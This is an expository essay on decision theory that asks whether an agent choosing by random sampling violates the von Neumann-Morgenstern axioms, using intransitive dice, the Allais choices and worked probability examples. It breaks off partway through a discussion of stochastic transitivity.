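# Does an agent that decides by random sampling violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and is it irrational?

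## The four axioms and the agent that samples

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between options with uncertain outcomes. Under the theory, an agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its best-known foundation. They set down conditions on an agent's preferences, now usually stated as four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), and showed that an agent who meets them all ranks options as if following the rule. Many decision theorists regard the axioms as requirements of rationality.

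Some agents make choices without computing this sum. A person choosing between two routes to work may recall one past trip on each and take the route that went better. On another morning, they may recall different trips and choose the other route. Which axioms such an agent violates, if any, depends on what "prefers" means when choices vary by chance. Whether violating an axiom would make the agent irrational is a separate question.

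### Lotteries, preferences and mixtures

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Its average payout is $180. A sure thing is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the expected utility of a lottery L is

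EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. A second million usually matters less to a person than the first, and u can flatten to reflect that.

The axioms concern a relation, written L ≽ M, which holds when the agent finds L at least as good as M. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the agent strictly prefers L to M (L ≻ M) when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, and is indifferent between them (L ~ M) when both hold.

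Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives a probability p of playing L and a probability 1 − p of playing N. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Heads pays $100, and tails leads to a second toss that pays $200 or nothing. This is an equal mixture of "$100 for sure" and "an even chance of $200", and the theory treats it as the one-stage lottery with the same final odds, which pays $100 half the time, $200 a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time.

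### The axioms one by one

Authors word the axioms slightly differently. The versions here are those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Faced with $50 in cash and an even chance of $110, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent. The axiom rules out having no view about how the two compare, which Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, calls a preferential gap. Such a gap is easy to confuse with indifference, but a small bonus distinguishes them. If the cash rises to $51, an indifferent agent will take it, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

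Transitivity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 whose preferences violate it. The academic is considering three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the grander title costs only $500. But the academic prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. These preferences form a cycle, so no contract is best.

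Continuity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. For example, if the outcomes are $100, $40 and nothing, a one-in-a-million chance of $100 is presumably worse than a sure $40, and a near-certain chance is better. Continuity requires some chance in between that the agent finds exactly as good as the $40. The usual objection is that nobody would accept any risk of death, however small, to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

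Independence requires that, for any third lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. For example, an agent that prefers $3 for sure to an 80% chance of $4 must also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4. The second pair is the same as the first, except that each option is played with only a 25% chance and otherwise pays nothing. The agent's choice matters only if the option is played, and in that case it faces the original pair.

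All four axioms constrain a single fixed preference relation. They place no condition on how the agent arrives at that relation, and they do not distinguish between occasions of choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* explicitly holds the agent's preferences constant through every sequence of trades it considers. If an agent's choices change from day to day, someone has to define such a relation for it before the axioms can apply. Even for ordinary agents, philosophers and economists disagree about what the relation describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. Economists who work with "revealed preference" take it to be the choices themselves, or the disposition to make them. On their reading, completeness is almost automatic, because the agent has to choose something.

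### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

For example, suppose the only possible outcomes are $0, $40 and $100. Set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Continuity implies that some chance of $100 is exactly as good to the agent as $40. Suppose that chance is 60%, and set u($40) = 0.6. Now compare an even chance of $40 with a 25% chance of $100. Independence lets us replace the $40 with a 60% chance of $100 without making the lottery any better or worse. The even chance of $40 then becomes a 30% chance of $100, which the agent prefers to a 25% chance. The expected utilities, 0.30 and 0.25, are necessarily in the same order. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that every lottery has a place in the ranking and that the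 substitutions carry over from one comparison to the next.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Any function a·u + b with a above zero represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Other changes can reverse the ranking of two gambles, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two even gambles, one between utilities 2 and 4 and the other between 0 and 5, with averages of 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. The utilities therefore have to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

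The theorem has two limits that matter for an agent that does not calculate expected utilities. First, an agent can be representable as an expected utility maximiser without being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* attributes this point to Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, and adds that an agent represented as a maximiser by one set of numbers can be represented as something else by another. Second, the theorem is pure mathematics, so it does not by itself show that an agent that breaks an axiom is irrational. That conclusion also requires the controversial premise that rational preferences obey the axioms.

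### The Allais choices

Most of the controversy has been about independence, and most of that goes back to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They are easiest to explain using a random draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
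| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People first choose between A, a sure one million, and B, a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between C, an 11% chance of one million, and D, a 10% chance of five million. Many people take A and then D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that 17 of 29 subjects did so in a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky.

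No utility function fits those answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so an unusual attitude to money cannot rescue the pair.

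In the table, the last column is the same for both options within each choice. Without that column, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, because both are choices between a million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. Independence therefore requires an agent to prefer A to B if and only if it prefers C to D.

Defenders of the theory, including Leonard Savage, concluded that the usual answers are a mistake. Lara Buchak holds that those answers are permissible, since a rational agent may give extra weight to the risk of the worst outcome. Others redescribe the outcomes. They argue that ending with nothing after turning down a sure million brings a disappointment that ending with nothing in the second choice does not, and that the contradiction disappears if this disappointment counts as part of the outcome. John Broome worries that, without some limit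 on redescription, no behaviour could ever violate the axioms.

The Allais preferences violate independence even when someone gives the same two answers every time, so the violation doesn't come from random choice.

### An agent that draws samples

The sampling agent, by contrast, has an ordinary utility function but makes unsteady choices. The economists Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) gave an early formal model of such an agent in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*. Their example is a newcomer to a town who tries each road to work once, or several times, and then sticks with whichever was best on average. The newcomer may try the best road on the day a baseball game blocks it, and so settle on a worse one. The trials can also be mental, based on memories of similar situations or on watching other people.

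Osborne and Rubinstein defined their procedure for games, where the uncertainty comes from other players' actions. In the version for lotteries, the agent has a fixed utility function and a fixed sample size n.

1. For each option, it draws n outcomes at random, independently, each outcome coming up with the probability it has in the lottery.
2. It averages the utilities of the outcomes it drew. That average is its estimate of the option.
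3. It picks the option with the higher estimate, and tosses a fair coin if the estimates are equal.
4. On the next occasion it forgets the old draws and starts again.

Suppose an agent must choose between 3 for sure and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and that its utility equals money. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so an agent that maximises expected utility always takes it. With n = 1, the sampling agent draws once from each option. Its estimate of the sure option is always 3, while its estimate of the gamble is 4 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. It therefore takes the gamble 80% of the time and the sure 3 the other 20%, even though the gamble is better by its own utility function.

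Osborne and Rubinstein note that a player who samples once needs only a ranking of outcomes, and that the sizes of the payoffs start to matter at two draws. If the prize rises from 4 to 4 million, an agent that draws once still takes the gamble 80% of the time, because the draw still yields nothing 20% of the time. More draws don't steadily improve the agent's choices. With two draws and a prize of 4, both draws must pay for the gamble's average to exceed 3, which happens 64% of the time, less often than with one draw. With a hundred draws, the average exceeds 3 about 89% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of draws grows.

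### Random estimates and random tastes

This agent's goals don't change. It always values 4 above 3 and 3 above 0, by the same amounts, and only its estimate of the gamble's value is random. Osborne and Rubinstein stress this about their players, who optimise given their beliefs and are "boundedly rational only in the way" they connect actions with consequences.

An agent with random tastes can look just like the agent that samples. Suppose a person values money at face value on 80% of days and is more cautious on the other 20%, when their utility is the square root of the money. On an ordinary day they take the gamble, because its expected utility is 3.2, against 3 for the sure 3. On a cautious day they decline it, because its expected utility is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, against about 1.73 for the sure 3. This person also takes the gamble 80% of the time but makes no errors, because each choice maximises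 expected utility under that day's utility function.

To tell them apart, offer a 90% chance of 4 against an 80% chance of 4. The person with changing tastes likes more money better in either mood and always takes the 90%. The one-draw sampler takes the worse ticket 45% of the time: in 8% of cases only the worse ticket's draw pays, and in 74% the draws tie and a coin decides. (The better ticket still comes out ahead, at 55%, in line with a result of Osborne and Rubinstein's that their players never choose a dominated action more often than the one that dominates it.)

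Economists have long known that the source of the randomness matters. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, showed that adding chance to the same theory in different ways can lead to very different, sometimes surprising, predictions. Strzalecki (2025), in *Risk*, a chapter of a book on random choice, covers both expected utility with random tastes and models that add random shocks to the value of each option. Chance can also enter after the agent has evaluated its options, when it picks one. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) combines this with sampling. Each agent evaluates its actions from k random observations of what others do, then applies a "logit" rule, which favours the action that looks better without always choosing it. As k grows, the sampling error fades and leaves only the noise in the pick,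 while if that noise shrinks instead, agents choose whatever did best in their sample. An observer who sees only that choices vary could attribute this to random tastes, noisy estimates or a noisy pick, which are different cases for the axioms.

### Two standards behind the word "irrational"

People who call an agent irrational may mean that its preferences are inconsistent or that it does worse than it could have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both ideas as part of expected utility theory, which requires an agent to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to its ends. It calls the relation between these two requirements a puzzle.

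An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still fail at its own goal. Suppose an agent wants money but always prefers the lottery with the lower average payout. Its preferences satisfy the axioms (the utility function is minus the money), but it will be poor. The academic with three contracts has circular preferences, which violate the axioms, but may never meet a dean who takes advantage of them. Gustafsson does not think that would make the academic's preferences rational. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such trades to expose a fault in the structure of the preferences. The argument does not depend on how likely the trades are to happen, and Gustafsson disclaims any aim of showing that acyclic preferences are useful.

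One argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to its likely results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent that faces the same gamble over and over will almost certainly average close to the gamble's expected utility per round, so choosing the option with the higher expected utility gives better results in the long run. Critics reply that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times in their lives, and that a bad run is still possible, though unlikely, even over many rounds.

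Judging an agent by its results also requires a benchmark. In the choice between 3 for sure and the gamble worth 3.2, the one-draw agent averages 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.16 per choice, which is 0.04 less than an exact maximiser gets. That difference is a pure loss if exact calculation takes nothing from the payoff, but if it takes 0.05 more than drawing a sample does, the exact maximiser ends up with less.

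## Which axioms fail under each definition of preference

The axioms require a fixed relation between lotteries, but a sampling agent's choices give only probabilities. For example, an agent that draws one sample picks an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 only 80% of the time. Sampling is only one source of this problem. DRMacIver (2022) argues in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* that as an option improves, no physical agent can switch at one exact point from never taking it to always taking it, because finding that point would require infinitely precise measurement or unlimited computation. Real agents therefore choose almost at random between options of nearly equal value, and for some pairs they must pick one option about 60% of the time.

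Write P(L, M) for the chance that the agent picks L when the choice is between L and M. There are three natural definitions of preference for such an agent:

- Always-chosen preference: the agent prefers L to M if P(L, M) = 1.
- Usually-chosen preference: the agent prefers L to M if P(L, M) is above 1/2, and is indifferent if P(L, M) is exactly 1/2.
- Average-estimate preference: the agent prefers L to M if its estimate of L is higher on average, over all the samples it might draw.

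The three definitions can disagree about a single pair of options. If the gamble's chance of winning falls from 80% to two-thirds, its expected utility is 2.67, and an agent that draws one sample chooses it over the sure 3 two-thirds of the time. The agent then prefers neither option by the always-chosen definition, the gamble by the usually-chosen definition, and the sure 3 by the average-estimate definition.

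Which axioms fail also depends on the definition:

| Definition | Completeness | Transitivity | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-chosen | Fails if "neither" means no preference, holds if it means indifference | Holds if "neither" means no preference, fails if it means indifference | Fails | Fails |
| Usually-chosen | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Average-estimate | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

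These entries are the same for every sample size. Calculations below without an author's name are original derivations from the four-step sampling procedure, and most can be done by hand.

### Always-chosen preference

A sampling agent always picks L over M only if the worst outcome of L is better than the best outcome of M. Otherwise, however many draws the agent takes, every draw from L could be its worst outcome and every draw from M its best, and the agent would then pick M or toss a coin. So if preferring means always choosing, the agent prefers 4 to 3 and 3 to 0, but it has no preference between two gambles whose ranges of outcomes overlap.

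That makes completeness fail. Between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. This remains true when the sure amount rises to 3.10, which indicates a preferential gap by the small-bonus test. If having neither preference counts as indifference, completeness holds by definition, but transitivity fails. The agent would be indifferent between the sure 3 and the gamble. It would also be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 4, because their estimates tie whenever every draw from the gamble pays. Yet it always takes the sure 4 over the sure 3.

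Continuity has two common wordings, which are equivalent for an agent that satisfies the other axioms. The first requires that, for any three ranked lotteries, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The second requires that a strict preference survive a small enough change in the probabilities. For example, if the agent prefers 4 to 3 and 3 to 0, it must also prefer some mixture of 4 and 0 to the sure 3. No mixture meets this requirement for a sampling agent. Even if the mixture pays 4 with probability 0.999999 and the agent draws ten times, it has a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of drawing ten zeros, so it doesn't always choose the mixture. If not always choosing the same option counts as having no preference, then no mixture is exactly as good as 3, and the agent violates the first wording too. If it counts as indifference, then every mixture of 4 and 0 is exactly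 as good as 3, which satisfies the first wording trivially but still violates the second.

Nobody could observe a failure that has a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of showing up. An obvious fix is to treat choice probabilities very close to 1 as equal to 1, but any cut-off would need a justification.

The failure of independence is much easier to see. The agent always takes 4 over 3. Mixing each half and half with 0 gives a choice between an even chance of 4 and an even chance of 3, with 0 otherwise. The agent draws once from each lottery. Half the time it draws the 4 and picks that lottery, and a quarter of the time both draws are 0 and it flips a coin. It therefore takes the better lottery 62.5% of the time. If each prize comes with probability p instead of one half, the figure is 1/2 + p²/2, which is 50.5% when p is 0.1. Mixing in a common third lottery always makes the choice uncertain, because when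 two mixtures share an outcome, the worst outcome of one can never be better than the best outcome of the other.

DRMacIver's *What might a continuous rational agent look like?* reaches the same result without assuming that the agent samples. It starts from choice probabilities, requires always-chosen preference to be a partial order (a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked), and requires choice probabilities to change continuously as lotteries change. Suppose the agent always chooses L over M, and both are mixed with a growing share of a third lottery, N. When only N remains, the two options are identical and the choice probability is 1/2. Because the probability can't jump, it must get arbitrarily close to 1/2 before that point, so the agent stops always choosing the L mixture, which violates independence. DRMacIver calls this loss of independence, in some sense, the "essential difference"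 between agents whose choices vary continuously and agents whose choices don't.

Randomness alone doesn't break independence under the usually-chosen definition, so that conclusion is too strong. The argument shows that the agent chooses its preferred option less often as the common part grows. Any drop below 100% ends an always-chosen preference, but a usually-chosen preference survives a drop from 100% to 51%. One of the post's examples is an agent that sometimes gives up comparing and flips a coin, and does so less often the further apart the two expected utilities are. That agent picks the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time in every pair, so its usually-chosen preferences satisfy all four axioms. The sampling agent violates independence because of how its errors arise.

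### Usually-chosen preference and the dice

Completeness is automatic here. P(L, M) and P(M, L) add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

Continuity also holds. Each draw from the mixture pL + (1 − p)N comes from L with probability p, so the chance that the agent chooses the mixture over M is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Polynomials are continuous, so if this chance is at least 1/2 when p is 1 and at most 1/2 when p is 0, it equals 1/2 at some p in between, as the axiom requires. This value of p usually differs from the one at which an expected utility maximiser is indifferent. For a mixture of 4 and 0 against a sure 3, it is 0.5 with one draw, 0.71 with two and 0.79 with three, compared with 0.75 for an expected utility maximiser.

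Transitivity fails for an agent that decides by drawing once from a gamble. Suppose the gamble pays 4 or 0 with equal chance. The agent takes it over a sure 3 or a sure 3.5 only when the draw is 4, which happens half the time. It is therefore indifferent between the gamble and either sure amount. Transitivity would then make it indifferent between 3 and 3.5, but it always takes 3.5.

Strict preferences can even run in a circle. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely outcomes:

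- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

When the agent draws once from A and once from B, there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. A wins in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B also wins in five of nine pairs against C, because its 6 beats 3 and 5 and its 8 beats all three. C wins in five of nine pairs against A, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4. So the agent usually takes A over B, B over C, and C over A.

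The cycle persists even when the lotteries differ in expected utility, so it is not just a way of breaking ties. All three lotteries currently have an expected utility of 5. If we subtract 0.1 from every outcome of A and add 0.1 to every outcome of C, the expected utilities become 4.9, 5 and 5.1, but the agent's choices still form the same cycle with the same probabilities.

Mathematicians know such lotteries as intransitive dice. According to Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła first noticed the effect in 1959, in a short note that doesn't mention dice. Martin Gardner made it famous in 1970 with a set of four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. Efron's dice amount to these lotteries:

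- 4 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0
- 3 for sure
- 6 with probability 1/3, otherwise 2
- 5 or 1 with equal chances

Each option beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability. The three definitions of preference disagreed on the first pair, where the agent usually turns down the sure 3 even though it has the higher expected utility. The agent makes the same kind of mistake with the next pair, usually taking the sure 3 over a lottery with an expected utility of 3.33.

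The winning probability in these cycles can exceed 5/9, up to a limit. Conrey and colleagues note that the maximum for four dice is 2/3. For three dice, *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) cites a proof that the probability can be any rational number strictly between 1/2 and (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

Economists call a preference for whichever lottery is likelier to deliver the better outcome a "preference for the most probable winner". *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) sets out conditions that characterise it. Blavatskyy considers someone who works out which lottery is likelier to win, or behaves as if they do. If we define an agent's preferences by what it usually chooses, an agent that draws once from each lottery and compares the outcomes has the same preferences without working out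 which lottery is likelier to win.

Blavatskyy proves that this preference is complete and continuous, and that it never favours a dominated lottery over the one that dominates it. It is also transitive when all the lotteries share the same three possible outcomes. Cycles and other failures of transitivity require at least four outcomes, which is the number in the example with 3, 3.5 and the even chance of 4. Independence can fail with only three.

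### Scaling down both chances

In the earlier choice between an 80% chance of 4 and a sure 3, multiplying both winning chances by the same number r gives a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8r and a safer option that pays 3 with probability r. This mixes each option with 0 in the same proportion, so independence requires the preference to stay the same.

With one draw from each, the gamble wins whenever its draw pays, since 4 beats both 3 and 0. If its draw doesn't pay, the best it can do is tie, and it then wins half the ties. The chance that the agent takes it is therefore

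0.8r + (1 − 0.8r)(1 − r)/2 = 1/2 + r(0.8(1 + r) − 1)/2.

The agent takes the gamble 80% of the time at r = 1 and 55% of the time at r = 0.5. At r = 0.25, where the choice is between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, it takes the gamble exactly 50% of the time. At r = 0.2 the rate is 49.6%, so the agent chooses the safer option slightly more often. The gamble has the higher expected utility for every r, so an agent that maximized the same utility function would always take it.

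The drop from 80% to 49.6% barely reverses the agent's majority choice, and someone who watched it make a few hundred choices would probably miss the reversal. Other numbers give a larger one. The agent takes a 60% chance of 4 over a sure 3 60% of the time. Dividing both chances by three gives a 20% chance of 4 and a one-in-three chance of 3, and the agent then takes the chance of 4 only 46.7% of the time.

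The reason is visible in a general formula for one draw. Let d(L, M) be the agent's margin for L over M, meaning P(L, M) − 1/2. Mix L and M with N, keeping a share p of each. With probability p² the draws come from L and M, with probability (1 − p)² they both come from N, and otherwise one option's draw competes with a draw from N. The new margin is

p²·d(L, M) + p(1 − p)·[d(L, N) − d(M, N)].

Independence requires that the bracket never outweigh the first term. But the bracket depends on how L and M each fare against N, which has little to do with how they fare against each other. In the scaled gamble, N is 0. The sure 3 always beats 0, for a margin of 0.5, while the gamble ties with 0 a fifth of the time, for a margin of 0.4. When p is small, most of the comparisons that aren't ties are against N, which favors the sure 3. If each lottery had a single score and the margins were differences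 between scores, the bracket would equal d(L, M), and neither this reversal nor the dice cycle could happen.

The sampling agent chooses the gamble over the sure amount, but switches to the safer option when both chances are small. This reverses the usual human pattern in experiments with stated probabilities, where many people start with the sure amount and switch to the riskier option. Blavatskyy points out that Barron and Erev (2003) found the same reversal in people who learned about gambles from feedback.

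The one-draw agent also passes the Allais test. Offered a sure million or option B, it picks B 54.5% of the time, because B's draw is better in 10% of cases, worse in 1% and tied in 89%, with ties split evenly. In the other pair, it picks D, the 10% chance of five million, 50.05% of the time. Choosing B and D more often than not is consistent with independence, though the majority for D is very small.

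Related models of choice fail the independence axiom for a similar reason. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) compares a certain payment with a gamble, then mixes each with an 80% chance of nothing, which corresponds to r = 0.2. Preference in that model violates the axiom because it is not linear in the probabilities.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the problem and can make it more pronounced. Suppose the agent draws ten times from each option and chooses between a 7% chance of 100 and a sure 5. The gamble's sample contains at least one win 51.6% of the time, which raises its average to 10 or more, so the agent takes the gamble slightly more than half the time. If both chances are halved, the agent chooses between a 3.5% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 5. The gamble's sample now contains a win only 30% of the time, and the other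 sample almost always contains a few 5s, so the agent takes the gamble only 30% of the time. The gamble has the higher expected utility in both choices, 7 against 5 and then 3.5 against 2.5.

### Average-estimate preference

An average of random draws is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its mean over all possible samples is the true expected value. With two draws from the 80% chance of 4, for example, the agent's estimate is 4 with probability 0.64, 2 with probability 0.32 and 0 with probability 0.04. The mean of these estimates, weighted by probability, is 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2, the gamble's expected utility.

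Average-estimate preference therefore ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does, whatever the sample size, and satisfies all four axioms. Independence holds because, if the agent's estimates of L and N average EU(L) and EU(N), its estimates of pL + (1 − p)N average p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N). The average for pM + (1 − p)N contains the same N term, so the term cancels when the two mixtures are compared, and they rank in the same order as L and M for any p > 0.

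Average-estimate preference achieves consistency by ignoring what the agent chooses. An agent that draws one sample usually takes a two-thirds chance of 4 over a sure 3, but under this definition it always prefers the sure 3. An economist who identifies preferences with choices would therefore reject the definition. It suits someone who thinks of preferences as goals, because the agent's utility function stays fixed and each estimate is a noisy attempt to apply it. An observer can also measure this preference without looking inside the agent. If utility equals money, the observer can ask the agent many times what sure sum would match the gamble, have it draw a fresh sample each time, and average the answers.

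The result also depends on the agent taking a plain average. A more optimistic agent might draw twice and use the better outcome as its estimate. A 60% chance of 4 yields nothing on both draws 16% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.84 × 4 = 3.36, and the agent prefers it to a sure 3. If both chances are halved, the estimates average 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 for a 30% chance of 4 and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for a 50% chance of 3. The preference reverses, so independence fails even when preference is defined by the average estimate.

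Bias doesn't always violate the axioms. An agent whose estimates were all half of what they should be would still rank every pair correctly. More generally, the axioms hold if the average estimate is an increasing function of expected utility. The best of two draws doesn't meet this condition, because it gives extra weight to good outcomes. This matters for models of human choice in which the agent deliberately oversamples extreme outcomes and then corrects by reweighting. A common form of the correction divides by the sum of the weights in the sample, which leaves a bias when samples are small.

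### What larger samples change

In the choice between the 80% chance of 4 and the sure 3, the agent's choice probability approaches 1 only slowly, and not in a straight line:

| Number of draws | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 100 | 89% |

The gamble's average exceeds 3 only if more than three-quarters of the draws pay, which requires all three draws in a sample of three but only four in a sample of five. A sample of three is therefore worse than a sample of one, and a small change in the gamble reverses the agent's more frequent choice. If the winning chance is 79%, the gamble is still worth 3.16, but the agent with three draws takes the sure 3 slightly more than half the time, because all three draws pay only 49.3% of the time (0.79³).

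Samples of this size are the relevant ones if the procedure is meant to describe people. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that Osborne and Rubinstein's procedure fitted data from simple two-player games best when it used six draws per action.

For any particular pair of lotteries with different expected utilities, an agent that takes enough draws will be more likely to choose the one with the higher expected utility than the other. Buhler, Graham and Hales (2018), in *Maximally Nontransitive Dice*, note that if two dice have different averages, the same die always has the better chance of a higher total from some number of rolls onwards. This is the die with the higher average, by the law of large numbers.

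That guarantee doesn't cover lotteries with equal averages, though more draws can still end a cycle between them. A, B and C all average 5. With two draws, the agent takes B over A with probability 44/81, and B over C and C over A with probability 41/81 each, so it ranks B first, then C, then A. Other dice need more draws. Buhler and colleagues examine three dice with faces 2, 6 and 7, then 1, 5 and 9, then 3, 4 and 8, which also average 5. These form a cycle with one roll each, the reverse cycle with two, no cycle with three, and the original cycle again with four. The ranking is permanently free of cycles only from nine rolls onwards. They also prove that for any number of dice, there is a set that never settles, because every possible pattern of wins and losses, including cycles, appears at infinitely many sample sizes.

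An agent with a fixed sample size faces a different difficulty, because other lotteries will trip it up. Take an agent that draws ten times and these three:

- T pays 100 with probability 7%, otherwise nothing.
- U pays 9, except for a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000.
- V pays 1, except for a 0.5% chance of winning 1,000.

The agent takes T over U 54% of the time, when its sample contains a win from T or, less often, the loss from U. It takes V over T 51% of the time, when T's sample has no win or V's has the 1,000. It takes U over V 90% of the time, when neither rare outcome turns up. This is another cycle, and the same method produces one for any sample size n. T's chance of winning must be close to 1 − (1/2)^(1/n), so that a sample contains a win about half the time, and the prizes and losses must be large enough for a single one to decide the comparison. With a larger sample, fewer choices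 go wrong, but some always do.

### Scoring every option on the same states

So far the agent has drawn a separate sample for each option. But often one set of facts determines the outcome of every option, and the agent can sample the facts instead. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might recall three past days and score both options on each day. Decision theorists call such facts states, and they use the term "act" for an option that assigns an outcome to each state.

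On any one occasion, this agent maximises expected utility. If two of the three remembered days were wet, it acts as if it believed that the probability of rain is two-thirds. Its ranking of acts for that sample is complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome does not change their order, as independence requires when mixtures are built out of states.

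However, the agent ranks acts, while the four axioms are about lotteries. A bet on heads and an equal bet on tails are the same lottery, an even chance of the same prize. An agent that samples a single toss will rank one bet above the other. No preference relation over lotteries can represent that ranking, because it would have to rank a lottery above itself.

Usually-chosen preference does a little better under this method. Suppose the 80% gamble and the sure 3 are scaled again, but one shared event of probability r decides whether the agent's chosen option is played. With a single sampled state, the options tie when the event doesn't occur, and the gamble wins 80% of the time when it does. The agent therefore takes the gamble with probability 1/2 + 0.3r, which is 56% at r = 0.2, so the reversal disappears. A larger sample can bring it back. With three sampled states and a 79% gamble, the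 agent usually takes the sure 3, as before. But if a fair coin decides whether either option is played, the agent takes the gamble 65% of the time, because often only one or two of the sampled states count, and the gamble usually does better in samples that small.

Majorities over samples can also go in a circle. Suppose three states are equally likely, and three acts pay as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
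|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose X pays more than Y in states 1 and 2, Y pays more than Z in states 1 and 3, and Z pays more than X in states 2 and 3. An agent that samples one of these states with equal probability and takes the option that pays more in it will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each with probability 2/3. With three dice rolled separately, the three probabilities can't all be that high. The states play the same role as voters in a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet found in elections in the eighteenth century, where every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

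When the agent samples two states, the cycle of preferences reverses, and it chooses Y over X with probability 5/9. When it samples three, the cycle returns to its original direction, and the agent chooses X over Y with probability 14/27. Yet all three acts are the same lottery, an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, and the agent's average estimate of each is 2 at every sample size.

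## Axioms written for choice probabilities

A theorist can put conditions directly on an agent's choice probabilities instead of deriving a preference relation from them. An agent whose choices vary then counts as consistent if its choice probabilities meet those conditions. Economists have proposed several sets of conditions for different kinds of randomness. Some let the agent's utility function change between occasions, while others hold it fixed and let the agent make errors.

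### Three versions of transitivity

Suppose an agent picks L over M at least half the time, and M over N at least half the time. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, compare three conditions on how often it must then pick L over N:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(L, N) ≥ 1/2.
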